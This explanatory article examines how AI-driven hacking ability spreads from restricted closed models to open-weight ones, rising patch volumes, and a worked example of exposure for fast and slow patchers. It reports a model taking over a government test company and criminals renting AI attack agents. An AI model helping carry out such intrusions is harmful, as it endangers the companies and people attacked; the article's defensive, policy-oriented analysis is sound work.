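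Safeguards on closed models protect against a given kind of crime only until open-weight models can carry it out. Mythos Preview first took over AISI's weakly defended test company in April 2026. With the same lag, an open-weight model would sometimes manage this between August and November 2026, or later if open models don't reproduce that jump. Once an unmonitored model can take over the badly defended companies that extortionists prefer, those companies gain little from restrictions on a closed model that can also take over hardened ones.

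Ordinary attackers face an extra delay because, as Walton pointed out, open-weight models still take considerable technical expertise and computing power to use, and novices lack both. Criminals have solved this kind of problem before by renting what they lacked. Meredith Burkart of Halcyon, an anti-ransomware company, told Axios that underground markets already sell home-grown AI models and tools that make sophisticated attacks easier to launch. A novice who can rent a ready-made agent doesn't need to know how to run one, although the seller may be a fraud or the product may be poor.

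Safeguards can therefore keep most criminals some months behind the best models while the lag lasts, but they can't keep any particular ability from criminals for long. The delay is useful if defenders fix their systems in the meantime.

### More patches than companies can install

AI companies are trying to give defenders a head start, as with the restricted releases of Mythos and Gemini 4 Carbon. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes for them, which OpenAI offered to trusted defenders. OpenAI's ordinary models can also help. With Daybreak Blue, both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra completed every task in OpenAI's tests of finding, analysing and patching flaws.

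AI has helped software makers find far more flaws. Uren reports that Microsoft's main monthly update fixed 570 flaws in July 2026, up from 200 in June, and that about a tenth were critical. Google fixed 428 in Chromium, the code behind its Chrome browser and Microsoft's Edge. Adobe moved from monthly to twice-monthly updates.

These numbers somewhat overstate the extra work, because Microsoft bundles its fixes and a company doesn't have to install all 570 one by one. But each bundle changes more software and could break something the company relies on, so a cautious administrator has more to test. Adobe's change doubles the number of regular updates.

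A fix protects a company only after someone installs it. Uren thinks many organisations install patches slowly and that some never will. Publishing a patch can make these organisations less safe for a while, because attackers can study it to find the flaw, and AI can speed that up. Even in 2023, many organisations were slower to install patches than criminals were to get exploit code. The PHP flaws showed how quickly problems can follow when news of an AI-found flaw gets out.

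Companies that patch quickly benefit first, along with customers of cloud services, whose providers install many of the fixes for them. A small firm without security staff could gain more by moving its email and files to a well-run cloud service than by getting access to a powerful model, though it would still have to secure its passwords and its own devices.

In July 2026 the US government also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reporting software flaws and coordinating the response. Better coordination could get fixes written sooner, but users would still have to install them. New software may also bring new flaws. Uren expects the big technology companies to use AI to write safer code, while most other people let coding agents write theirs with little thought for security.

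### Safer for one company, riskier for another

The same technology can help one company and harm another. A company is exposed to a known flaw from the day attackers have an exploit until the day it installs the patch. It is also exposed to flaws that only attackers know about, which have no patch yet.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before AI, 10 serious flaws a year became public in the software a company uses, and exploits appeared seven days after each patch. Flaws that attackers kept secret added 100 days of exposure a year, counting each flaw separately. With AI, software makers find and fix 30 flaws a year, including most of the secret ones, which cuts the exposure from secret flaws to 20 days a year. But exploits now appear one day after each patch.

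| Time the company takes to install a patch | Yearly exposure before AI | Yearly exposure with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 days | 20 days |
| 3 days | 100 days | 80 days |
| 60 days | 630 days | 1,790 days |

For the slowest company, the first figure is 10 × (60 − 7) + 100 = 630 and the second is 30 × (60 − 1) + 20 = 1,790. Its exposure nearly triples, even though it patches as quickly as before. Exposure falls slightly for the company that takes three days and sharply for the one that takes a day. Before AI, those two were equally safe because both patched before exploits appeared. A company that was once considered well maintained could therefore become more exposed if exploits arrive faster than it can react.

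If a fifth of companies take three days and the rest take 60, average exposure rises about 2.8 times. Exposure rises by roughly that much for the slow companies but falls for the fast ones. The average also doesn't account for how attackers choose their targets. Extortionists go where break-ins are easy, so slow companies would probably make up an even larger share of victims than before.

Patching helps only against software flaws. An extortionist with a stolen password can log in to a fully updated system, and faster patching does not reduce the help an AI agent provides after that. A second login step, a well-segmented network and someone monitoring the alarms would all do more.

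Better defence can also reduce harm without reducing AI's advantage over unaided hacking, if that advantage is measured as a ratio. Suppose attackers get into 10% of the companies they try with AI and 2% without it, an uplift of 8 percentage points, or a fivefold gain. If defenders halve both rates, to 5% and 1%, the uplift falls to 4 percentage points but the gain is still fivefold. If they instead cut the original rates by four-fifths, to 2% and 0.4%, a trial would still show a fivefold gain, even though attackers with AI would succeed in no more of their attempts than attackers without it did before.
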